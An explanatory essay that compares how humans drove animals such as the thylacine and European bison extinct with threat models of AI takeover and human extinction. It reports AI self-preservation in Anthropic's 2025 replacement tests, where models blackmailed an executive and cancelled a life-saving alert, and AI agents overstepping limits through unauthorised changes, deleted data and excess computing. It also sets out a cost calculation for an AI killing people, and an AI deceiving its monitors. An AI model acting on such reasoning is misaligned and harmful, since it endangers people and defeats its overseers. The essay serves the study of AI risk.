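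Other studies start with a record of a population's size over time and calculate how closely it follows hunting, temperature or the spread of farmland. The "variance explained" is the share of the variation in population size that these causes account for together. The method has difficulty separating the effects of two causes that change at the same time, as in Montana, where homesteaders ploughed up the prairie just as the state raised its wolf bounty. It can also miss a cause that never changes. If the same number of hunters work a range every year, their number explains none of the variation in the herd, even if they are slowly wiping it out.

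For living species, researchers mostly count how many face each threat, using the IUCN's Red List, which records the threats to tens of thousands of species. In these counts, hunting that kills one animal in a hundred can count the same as hunting that kills half of them. *LIFE* (2025), which introduces a measure of how land use affects extinctions, cites Red List figures showing that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because many species face several threats, so they can't be each threat's share of the decline.

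### The thylacine

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial predator that weighed about 17 kilograms. Between 2,000 and 4,000 probably lived in Tasmania when Europeans settled there in 1803. Farmers believed that thylacines killed their sheep, and in 1886 the government introduced a bounty. By 1909 the government had paid for 2,184 thylacines, and people may have killed up to twice that number. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

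Bounty payments for thylacines fell suddenly after 1905, which some researchers took as a sign of an epidemic. In 2003 the economist Erwin Bulte and two colleagues published a model in which the species survived the bounty, which suggested that something else had caused its extinction. Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *No need for disease* with two kinds of simulation.

One kind of model simulated only the thylacines. It included the bounty kills and assumed that thylacines lost all the land the government granted to settlers. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as an extinction if the population fell to 50 or fewer.

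| Assumptions | Runs ending in extinction, starting from 2,000 | Starting from 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded kills | 27% | 0% |
| Twice the recorded kills, with inbreeding and trouble finding mates | 100% | 20% |
| The same, with an epidemic that raised death rates by 40% from 1906 to 1909 | 100% | 78% |

In a wider set of runs, this model usually reproduced the extinction only if people had killed far more thylacines than the records show, the starting population was small, or thylacines bred slowly. This held even when the model included a severe epidemic.

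The other kind of simulation added grass, the kangaroos and wallabies that thylacines were thought to eat, and the sheep that competed with this prey for grass. A sheep eats 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as a kangaroo. As the flocks grew, the prey became scarcer, and by 1886 thylacine numbers had fallen by an average of 52%, compared with 38% in the model without prey. This simulation included no disease, yet it produced extinctions across the full range of starting populations. Human hunting of kangaroos and wallabies made little difference.

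The formula for the growth of a bison herd helps explain the result. If the land can feed C animals and r is their growth rate when food is plentiful, the most that hunters can take each year without wiping them out is

r × C / 4

Prowse and colleagues estimated r at 0.34. The table applies the formula to a starting population of 2,000, using the average declines from the two simulations.

| Situation in 1886 | Thylacines the land can feed | Largest yearly kill they can survive |
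|---|---|---|
| No change since 1803 | 2,000 | 170 |
| After the 38% decline | 1,240 | 105 |
| After the 52% decline | 960 | 82 |

The government paid for an average of 91 thylacines a year. In this rough calculation, the thylacines could have survived the bounty if they had kept their prey, and a smaller population could have lived alongside the sheep without the bounty. Removing either cause would have saved them, so it makes no sense to call the bounty 60% or 40% responsible. With 4,000 thylacines at the start, the last figure in the table would be 163, and the bounty would have wiped them out only if people had killed nearly twice as many as the records show.

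The simulations show that disease wasn't needed to explain the extinction, but there may still have been an epidemic. Melbourne Zoo lost 16 thylacines to an unknown illness between 1901 and 1903. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* mentions outbreaks resembling distemper in captive thylacines. The idea of an epidemic is very hard to test because, according to the paper, such viruses would probably not survive in museum skins or bones.

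A newer study raises doubts about the role of sheep. Weisbecker, Pask and colleagues (2026), in *Skull morphology of the extinct Tasmanian tiger suggests unique biting style*, compared thylacine skulls with those of other predators. They concluded that thylacines snapped up fairly small, fast prey weighing about 8 kilograms, around 45% of their own weight. An adult kangaroo weighs several times as much. If thylacines lived mainly on smaller animals, competition between sheep and kangaroos would have hurt them less. Prowse and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting other prey supply more than three quarters of what a thylacine needed in some of their runs.

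The skulls also suggest that the farmers were wrong about the threat. Weisbecker thinks thylacines may occasionally have attacked young livestock but were "not the threat that was claimed", according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Tasmanian Tiger Was Branded a Livestock Killer*. Prowse and colleagues cite a search that found only six published accounts of thylacines preying on sheep, the last from 1871. The bounty was still threat removal, because the farmers and the government acted on the belief that they would gain a lot if the thylacines vanished, even though they would have gained little.

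### European bison

*Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction* (Pilowsky, Brown and colleagues, 2023) covers the past 21,000 years of the European bison, a relative of the American species. The European bison died out in the wild in 1927, and conservationists later reintroduced it from captive animals.

The researchers built 55,000 simulations covering Europe and western Asia. Each combined reconstructions of climate, vegetation, farmland and human population with a different set of guesses about how fast bison bred, how far they moved and how heavily people hunted them. The team kept the 25 simulations that best matched 120 dated fossils and the places where bison still lived in 1850.

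In these simulations, bison numbers fell sharply about 14,700 years ago, when the climate warmed quickly. The land could soon feed as many bison as before, but the population did not recover, probably because a growing number of people were hunting it. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the simulated bison numbers, and human numbers, temperature and land use together explained 89% of the variance. Human numbers, the measure of hunting pressure, were the main factor, while land use had only a slight negative effect.

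The 89% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes simulated bison, not real ones. The researchers built in a rule that more people meant more hunting, so a fit to the results was likely to find a link between people and bison. The simulations could match the fossils and later records only if people hunted bison steadily, which is better evidence for hunting. Even with steady hunting, the simulations left too many bison alive in 1870, when about 3,560 remained. Matching that number took a further 30% increase in hunting after 1500, when guns were spreading.

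The team also ran the best simulations without hunting, without changes in land use, and without either. In 1500, bison still lived farther east in Russia in the runs without hunting, and farther west in the runs without land-use change. Farming therefore had little effect on the total but determined whether bison survived in some regions. The warming climate, rather than people, had already driven them out of much of western Europe, Anatolia and Siberia.

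In parts of southern Denmark and France, the simulated bison survived until 1500 only if the researchers removed both hunting and land-use change, because either one was enough to wipe them out. A researcher who removed one cause at a time would have seen no difference and might have concluded that neither mattered. For the thylacine, removing one cause at a time could make each look fully responsible.

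### The ancient extinctions

Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that were alive late in the ice ages, only 11 survived to the year 1000. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) review the evidence on whether people or the climate caused these extinctions, and conclude that it was mainly people.

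Much of the argument that humans contributed more than climate rests on timing. The climate had swung between cold and warm many times in the previous million years, sometimes more severely than in the last ice age, without killing off large animals in this way. Relatives of the elephant had lived in North America for 16 million years before they disappeared. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions came around or after the time modern humans arrived.

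Where the extinctions happened is also evidence that people contributed to them. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses of large mammals country by country. Extinctions were most severe where humans were newcomers, and milder in Africa.

Saltré et al. (2016) compared the dates of extinctions with the climate record and reached the conclusion in their title, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*. But archaeologists have found no sites in Australia or New Guinea where people killed these animals, so the case for hunting there depends on timing and on the lack of a good alternative explanation.

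The case for climate is stronger in North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated human and large-animal populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in each period. They reasoned that if hunting caused the extinctions, animal numbers should have fallen as human numbers rose. They found this pattern in three cases, while five others fitted climate change better. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) reports that large-animal numbers in North America followed the climate rather than human population growth.

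In *Destructive by nature?*, Cardini (2025) notes that recent, sophisticated analyses still reach opposite conclusions. Cardini also argues that people could have been decisive even if climate change contributed, since most of these animals had survived earlier climate changes when no modern humans were hunting them. So a warming that would once have reduced their numbers for a while could have become fatal once hunters stopped them from recovering, as seems to have happened to European bison.

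### How hunters could miss an extinction

Most large animals, like orangutans, breed slowly, so hunters don't have to kill many to wipe out a species. A small human population could therefore have killed off many species. There were a few million people at most, according to Our World in Data's *The largest mammals have always been at the greatest risk of extinction* (2022).

Hunters can wipe out large animals without preferring them to other prey. Suppose a population of a million large animals can grow by at most 2% a year, and hunters kill 2.5% of it each year. The population then shrinks by 0.5% a year, or 14% over a hunter's working life of 30 years, which would be hard to notice among good and bad seasons, especially without a count. After 2,000 years, only about 44 animals are left. If the same hunters also kill 2.5% a year of a deer population that can grow by 25%, the deer settle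 at about nine tenths of the number the land can feed.

This example assumes that people keep killing the same percentage as the animals become rare. They might do so if they lived mainly on deer and small game and killed a mammoth whenever they met one, as Montana cowboys shot any wolf they came across. People who depended on mammoths would have noticed the decline sooner, because they would have gone hungry.

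Nobody knows what the hunters noticed, but much of the evidence is consistent with slow losses. In South America, the sites where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that hunters swept across continents and exterminated everything within a few centuries. They also cite a simulation by the palaeontologist John Alroy, which predicted that human hunting would hit the largest species hardest.

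If a few hunters were enough to cause the decline, the tests that favour climate in North America are weaker evidence. They check whether animals declined as the human population grew, but a small, steady number of hunters could cause a long decline without any growth. This also makes the hunting explanation harder to disprove, since it no longer predicts a clear link between human and animal numbers.

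Hunters would not have intended this kind of extinction, but they killed each animal deliberately for its meat. They would have been slightly worse off if the species had vanished, so these deaths belong under harvest.

### Threats to living species

Direct killing is still the most common threat to very large animals. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019) examined 362 species, including mammals and fish over about 100 kilograms and birds, reptiles and amphibians over about 40 kilograms. Of the species with enough information, 70% were declining and 59% were threatened with extinction. Killing for meat or body parts was a threat to 159 (98%) of the 162 threatened species for which there were data. According to Popular Science's *We are eating large animals into extinction*, 2% of very large species have died out in the past 500 years, compared with 0.8% of all vertebrates.

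The 98% figure counts every species for which hunting was *a* threat, although EcoWatch reports it as the share for which hunting was "the biggest danger." EcoWatch also quotes the study as saying most species faced several threats at once, usually including damage to their habitat. *We're Eating the Earth's Biggest Animals Into Extinction, Report Says* (Reints, 2019) explains that "harvesting" included animals that fishing crews caught by accident. The tally therefore combines deliberate killing with some side effects of fishing, so it can't show how many of the 159 species people kill on purpose.

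*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) combined studies that had compared the effects of different causes. It found that, for living things as a whole, changes in the use of land and sea had done the most damage, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, and then pollution. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, also ranks land-use change first on land and in fresh water, according to *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* (2023).

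These rankings differ mainly because they cover different species. Most living things are small, and nobody hunts the typical beetle or wildflower, but a farmer can destroy everything in a small valley by ploughing it. Hunters and fishermen will travel far for a rhino or a sturgeon, and these animals breed too slowly to replace many losses. Large animals can also sometimes survive in damaged habitat if people leave them alone. On Borneo, two thirds of the orangutan losses were in forest that was still standing.

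The rankings also measure different things. Ripple and colleagues counted how many species faced each threat, while Jaureguiberry and colleagues compared how much harm each cause had done. A ranking by harm depends on which kind of harm is measured. For example, Jaureguiberry and colleagues found that climate change does more to alter which species live together than to reduce the populations of individual species.

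### How causes multiply

Habitat loss and hunting often do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. One reason is that the number of animals hunters can safely take each year is r × C / 4, where C is the number of animals the land can feed and r is the rate at which they breed. Ploughing up land lowers C, and poor food or disease can lower r. If both fall by half, the number hunters can safely take falls to a quarter. Suppose a herd could survive the loss of 40 animals a year and hunters were taking 20. After those changes it could survive the loss of only 10, so the same hunting would wipe it out.

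One cause can also create another, as when farmers on Borneo killed orangutans that raided their new crops. Tasmanian settlers brought in sheep, which ate the grass that the thylacines' prey fed on, and then demanded a bounty on thylacines to protect the sheep.

People have often killed large mammals on purpose, so "side effect" is often the wrong description of how they destroyed them. The Tasmanian government paid people to kill thylacines, and hunters killed European bison for food, skins and prestige. People wanted the horn of the West African black rhino, which is Tegmark's own example. "Side effect" does fit the vaquita, which nobody wants to catch. In many of the cases of deliberate killing, the loss of land or food made the killing more dangerous to the species, and the people who caused that loss may not have thought about the animals at all.

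## Which AI threat models match which cause

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause a given harm. People who fear that AI will destroy humanity hold several, which can be sorted with the same question as the animal cases. If everyone on Earth vanished overnight, with no effort or risk on the AI's part, would the AI be better off, worse off or no different? An AI that would be better off has a reason to hunt down survivors, as government hunters did with the last wolves. If it would be no different, it has no reason to look for survivors or to stop whatever is killing them.

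### People as a threat

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a threat model that resembles the wolf campaign. In it, a *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, kills people because that takes less effort than guarding against any rival AI they might build. Soares gives this as a reason for the AI to kill people in addition to its use for the resources they live on.

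The choice between killing and guarding comes down to a sum. Killing pays if

K < M + p × L

where K is the cost of killing everyone, including the risk that the attempt fails, M is the cost of keeping watch on people instead, p is the chance that they build a rival anyway, and L is what the rival would take. Suppose that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have to spend 2% of its resources on keeping watch, that people would still have a 10% chance of building a rival, and that the rival would take half of everything. Leaving people alive then costs the AI 2% + 5% = 7% of what it could have had, and it gains by killing them if it can do so for less.

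Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this reason applies best to weak AI systems. A weak system might have to threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only way to make sure they were harmless. A very powerful system could bring the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion while using less than a trillionth of its resources. The risk and the resources needed to reduce it are then both tiny, so almost any other consideration could decide whether the system kills people.

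*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers how many people would die in an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot reverse. Redwood expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people than stronger ones would. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and more rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies might do better by killing fewer people.

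People could also become a threat by objecting to what an AI does. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument that almost any goal would end in human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. One step in the argument is that people would resist large changes to their environment even if they could survive them, which could make killing them first useful to the AI. Farmers came to treat orangutans as pests in much the same way, after planting crops where the animals used to feed. In the AI 2027 scenario, too, the AI finds people in the way only after it has built its factories.

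An AI that killed people only because it feared a rival would have less reason to continue as their number fell. The last thousand people on Earth could not run a chip factory, whereas even the last wolf in a county could still kill a calf. The AI might therefore stop before killing everyone, much as bounty hunters stopped when wolves became scarce, unless it worried about what the survivors' descendants might build.

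The best evidence about present systems comes from tests that threaten a model with replacement. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in an invented company where an executive planned to replace them. Many tried to blackmail the executive. In a more contrived version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. This is a small-scale case of threat removal, because the model kept its place only if the executive was out of the way. But the researchers had created both the motive and the means, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

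An incentive also doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which examines what would have to go wrong at each stage of a catastrophe, models the incentive to avoid being switched off by comparing the expected results of continuing and stopping. The AI's goal favours staying on if continuing has the better expected result. It may not, for instance if another system can finish the task. Even if it does, a trained system may not act on the incentive, or may be unable to prevent the shutdown. For Soares's threat model to occur, an AI would have to act on such an incentive against all of humanity and win.

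### People as fuel or material

Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes a harvest. An AI that has already taken control and no longer needs human workers collects living things for their energy and useful chemicals. Critch and Tsimerman's story ends this way. Two AI systems take over, win a war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors entertained while robots quietly build an economy that can run without humans. The systems then use the living world, including people, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based AI.

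People would make poor fuel. All human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, and burning a body yields roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, before subtracting the energy needed to dry it. The total is about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is what the Earth receives from the sun in about 25 seconds. Plants hold far more energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning all the living things on a square metre would yield, once, about as much energy as collecting ten days of sunlight there.

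Soares thinks even a small energy gain would be worth collecting, because it would let the AI expand a little sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. That follows if the AI has no other use for its time and machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that having more options can never make an agent's best option worse, as long as acquiring them takes no resources, but collecting eight billion unwilling people would take time and machines.

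Hunters could make good money from bison, but an AI would gain very little from using human bodies as raw material. If it could build machines out of human bodies, it could surely build them out of rock, seawater and air.

No AI system collects matter for its own use, so neither tests nor incidents provide evidence about this threat model. Companies do use AI to harvest people's time and attention. Their recommendation systems choose videos and posts that keep users watching, and the companies would lose their income if the users disappeared. They therefore have a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily to leave them better off.

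### Land, sunlight and a livable climate

Soares and Yudkowsky consider a third outcome the most likely, in which the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The steps are much like those that turned prairie into wheat fields. An AI takes control and builds factories, power stations and machines that build more of the same. Its industry grows until it has covered the farmland, blocked the sunlight or overheated the air, and people can no longer survive.

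This threat model assumes that the AI is powerful enough to ignore objections, wants to grow quickly and has no reason to keep people alive. Redwood Research agrees that people would die under these assumptions. It adds that if several AIs held power, not all of them would have to want growth, because those that did would expand unless the others stopped them.

The heat from an AI's industry could be enough on its own to ruin the climate. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry also starts at 20 terawatts, doubles every year and runs on nuclear fusion, which adds new heat instead of redirecting sunlight. After ten years it would give off about 20,000 terawatts, or 17% as much as the sunlight. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the heat it sheds, so the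 Earth would warm by about 4%, or roughly 10°C. Two years later the warming would be about 35°C. Christiano thinks that ruining the climate through rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than an AI enclosing the sun to collect its light.

Strictly speaking, only the heat is a side effect, because the AI has a use for the land but not for the heat. In both cases, though, the AI gains little or nothing from people's absence. Like a farmer who ploughs up a meadow, it would go ahead whether or not anyone lived there.

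#### Losing the land without a takeover

In a slower version, no AI attacks anyone or breaks the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them content.

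If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose to firms that don't. Wages fall, and companies increasingly produce for AI-run businesses instead of households. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could vote to protect their incomes, but the companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the same governments. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but no longer decide much. In *absolute* disempowerment, they are outbid for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford to live.

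The price of bread shows how that could happen. Suppose a hectare earns its owner $1,000 a year under wheat but would earn $3,000 under solar panels that power AI. As owners switch to solar, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises. Normally they would stop switching once wheat also earned $3,000, because people would rather pay three times as much for bread than go hungry. But if most people have lost their wages, they can't pay that much, so the price stays too low and owners keep switching. Like antelope that need grassland, people without money would need farmland but have no way to raise its price.

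Critch and Tsimerman tell almost the same story as their example of humanity dying without anyone intending it. Robots gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs and become the main producers and customers. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, and most people starve. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also traces a path from AI replacing workers to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. It describes this path as unintentional and involving many systems instead of one.

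Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would select for AIs that are indifferent to people, even if AIs did not start out that way. One firm could tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has all of the first one's options and more, so it will sometimes win business that the first cannot. Over many rounds, firms copy the systems that win. In the formula G + w × W, any weight w that an AI puts on other people's welfare reduces the G it achieves, so competition removes that weight. Laws and customers can push the other way, for instance when a company loses more from a scandal than it gained by cheating.

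Wild herds on good farmland are a closer match for people in such an economy than the cattle on an industrial farm to which Kulveit and colleagues compare them. Like those people, the cattle depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence. But a farmer feeds cattle because they are worth money, and people in this scenario no longer would be, so the comparison is too hopeful.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these accounts society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, before the worst happens. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off strikes, bans or open conflict while people still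 have power.

This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth or quiet. Whether resistance would succeed probably depends on how early it comes. People who strike while firms still need them can win a great deal. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people protest after they have lost their economic and political power. Machines then kill the violent protesters "as pests", so the matching cause changes from habitat conversion to threat removal.

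Evidence about present systems covers only the beginning of this path. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large study of how real conversations with AI assistants might weaken people's control over their own lives, found users who treated the AI as an authority. Others appeared to send, word for word, messages it had written for them about important personal decisions. A person who lets an assistant write a message to their partner gives up some control but still has an income and a vote. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time, though the study did not establish why.

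Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, provide a small example of taking too many resources. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed reports of roughly 550 incidents involving such agents. In 48 of them someone lost money, mostly because the agent had reserved far more computing capacity than the job needed. The agents seem to have ignored a cost that someone else was paying, and the study doesn't suggest that they were trying to gain power. An indifferent optimizer would ignore such costs too, but in these incidents the person paying could cancel the extra capacity.

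It is also hard to know what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of human control over military systems could be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It says researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for the military alone.

### Plans that leave people out

In the purest side-effect model, people play no part in the AI's plans. The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates it with the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby and probably never thought about it. An AI might kill people in the same way by building a new kind of power plant, releasing waste heat from its computers, or removing oxygen from the air to prevent rust and fires. Someone who could read all of the AI's thoughts would find no plan to kill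 anyone, and would have to work out for themselves that its projects would be deadly.

Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions humans cause happen this way. That may be about right for plants and insects, but only a few large mammals, such as the vaquita, fit this pattern. Fishers don't set fewer nets as vaquitas drown, and similarly an AI's computers would not give off less heat as people died.

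Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, finds this model less likely than one in which the AI deceives people on purpose. He argues that developers don't want their systems to seize power and will be watching for it, so an AI that succeeds anyway has probably planned around what they would notice. Shlegeris also suggests asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of what it proposes. Wentworth replies that nobody knows how to train an AI to base its answer on what it actually expects to happen, and that people would not think to ask about effects they cannot foresee.

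Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree mainly about how large the gap in ability between AI and humans would be. Wentworth compares humanity to a group of protesters whom a competent official never needs to notice. Shlegeris accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over without thinking about human resistance, as people can build a house on an ant colony without outwitting the ants. Shlegeris has the better argument for an AI that still runs on computers its developers can switch off.

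It also matters whether the AI knows what it is doing to people. The wolfers who poisoned eagles saw the dead birds every few days, while the army that brought rinderpest to Africa probably didn't know its cattle were sick. If researchers learned to get honest answers from an AI, they could in principle find out about a plan it knows is deadly, but not about a danger it has overlooked.

#### Why an optimizer gives up whatever its goal omits

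An AI can ruin people even if it is aware of them. Suppose it can use a share x of some resource, such as land, for its goal and leave 1 − x for people. If its score is x, the best choice is x = 1, which leaves people nothing. The same is true with diminishing returns. If the score is √x, using the last hundredth of the land raises it only from 0.995 to 1, but the AI still gains by using it because what people lose is not part of the score. A limit on the goal would help. An AI with no use for more than 0.6 of the land gains nothing by taking the rest, although it has no reason to be careful with what it leaves.

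Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world but give the AI a goal that mentions only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, and the AI's score always rises with each feature in its goal. If the AI's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

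Their example is a system that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and they judge the system by the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal, because variety is costly to measure and well-being is very hard to measure. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume that no value can fall below zero.

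| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete goal helps at first and then does more harm than good. Designers who judged the system by its early results would conclude that the goal was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can avoid this harm, at least in theory, by changing the goal at regular intervals to suit the current state of the world, but this works only if the AI lets them change it.

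A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. If its designers also give it a twentieth of that reward for every moment it spends in a state that helps it reach the goal, it earns most by staying there forever. An AI given a small reward for gathering money or energy might likewise keep gathering them and never use them for their intended purpose. No amount would be enough for it, which makes the loss of land and sunlight more likely.

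Such models illustrate the argument but cannot establish that it applies to the real world. Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need to test whether extreme optimization leads to extinction. For instance, "humans" and "harm" could not be built in as basic elements, it would have to be possible to take apart almost anything in the model, and the AI would need realistic ways around the limits placed on it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, by contrast, well-being is just one of four numbers. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting every condition would be too complicated to solve, so current scientific methods could miss a real danger.

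#### Side effects in today's agents

Researchers have measured side effects in current AI agents more directly than any other part of these threat models. For *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model make small, innocent-looking changes to ordinary coding tasks until another model completed the task and also did damage that nobody had asked for. They then gave the best 150 of 1,046 such tasks to newer, stronger agents. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% of all cases they also caused the damage, and only 37% ended safely.

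In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it runs twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file. The user wants to keep that file but hasn't said so, and the agent treats it as expendable. This is closer to ploughing a meadow than to accidentally catching a porpoise in a net, because emptying the file is how the agent reaches its goal.

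The 58% is a poor guide to everyday use, since Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already led weaker models to do harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with traps such as two emails that both fit the user's description. The models made unauthorised changes in 15% of all runs, and in 13% of the runs that achieved what the user wanted. They did worst on ambiguous requests, where they went ahead without asking 39% of the time despite instructions to ask. When those tasks are excluded, 4% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

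Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Competence therefore doesn't determine how often a model causes side effects, and developers can probably reduce them without making a system less useful.

Agents have done some serious damage outside the laboratory. Of the incidents that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* collected, 31% involved lost data, and nearly 60% caused damage that the study rated high or critical. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a misplaced file, so these shares are probably much higher than they would be among all mishaps. The agents were working on a particular computer for a particular user, who could restore a backup or stop using them. An agent that deletes a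 file because nobody told it not to has the same flaw as Wentworth's imagined AI, but far less power.

### Which cause is the most likely

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%, and gives four reasons it might. He thinks the most likely is conflict between powerful AI systems. A civilisation as a whole gains little by developing a few days faster, but those days could decide a war, so each side might seize what people need to live. He also thinks a weak AI might kill people to win control, and that an AI might have motives that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre, being unwilling to wait or disliking people. He considers pure indifference, in which the AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally while taking resources, less likely than any of these.

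Redwood Research appears to rank them in the opposite order. It puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AI takes over. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that. The takeover itself has a 5% chance of killing everyone if industrial expansion does not, and an active wish to kill people adds about 4%.

Part of the disagreement is about labels. When Christiano's warring AIs take farmland and power stations from people, the people die because they have lost their habitat, and the AIs would have taken the same things if no one had lived there. Redwood Research lists a race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one way industrial expansion could kill people. The same deaths can therefore appear under "conflict" in one list and "industrial expansion" in the other.

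Christiano and Redwood Research also answer slightly different questions, since Christiano is mostly discussing billions of deaths and Redwood Research's 15% refers to the death of everyone. Redwood Research's estimates of average deaths from the two causes are much closer together than its estimates of extinction. It expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average, and the takeover itself to kill about 25% if expansion hasn't already killed everyone. An AI fighting for control may need to kill very few people or very many to win. Industry that makes the whole planet uninhabitable kills everyone the AI doesn't shelter.

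Soares doesn't expect long wars between AIs, because he thinks a single system would quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, Christiano's main reason mostly no longer applies and indifference matters more. All these numbers are personal judgements, and Redwood Research calls its own notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. But the arguments behind the numbers suggest that threat removal is most likely while AI systems are only slightly stronger than people or are fighting one another, and that the loss of land and climate becomes more likely once they have won. Plans that ignore people altogether would require the largest lead.

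Critch and Tsimerman do not rank their five categories, and in three of them humans intend to kill. Automated drone fleets turn a border dispute into a world war, a robotics company releases a deadly pathogen to save itself from governments, and a small group that wants everyone dead uses AI to plan it. The comparison with animals is of little use for these cases. It fits habitat conversion, in which nobody intends to kill, and the category in which AI intends to. The story for the second of these also involves several causes. The AI first takes over because people might switch it off, then fights a war, and harvests the survivors only at the end.

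*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sorts the dangers by where they begin: an AI with the wrong goals, a person with harmful ones, a badly run organisation, or competition that rushes everyone into taking risks. Only the first directly involves an indifferent optimizer. Competition looks more like hide hunting on the plains, where each hunter had reason to keep shooting even though together they were destroying their own trade.

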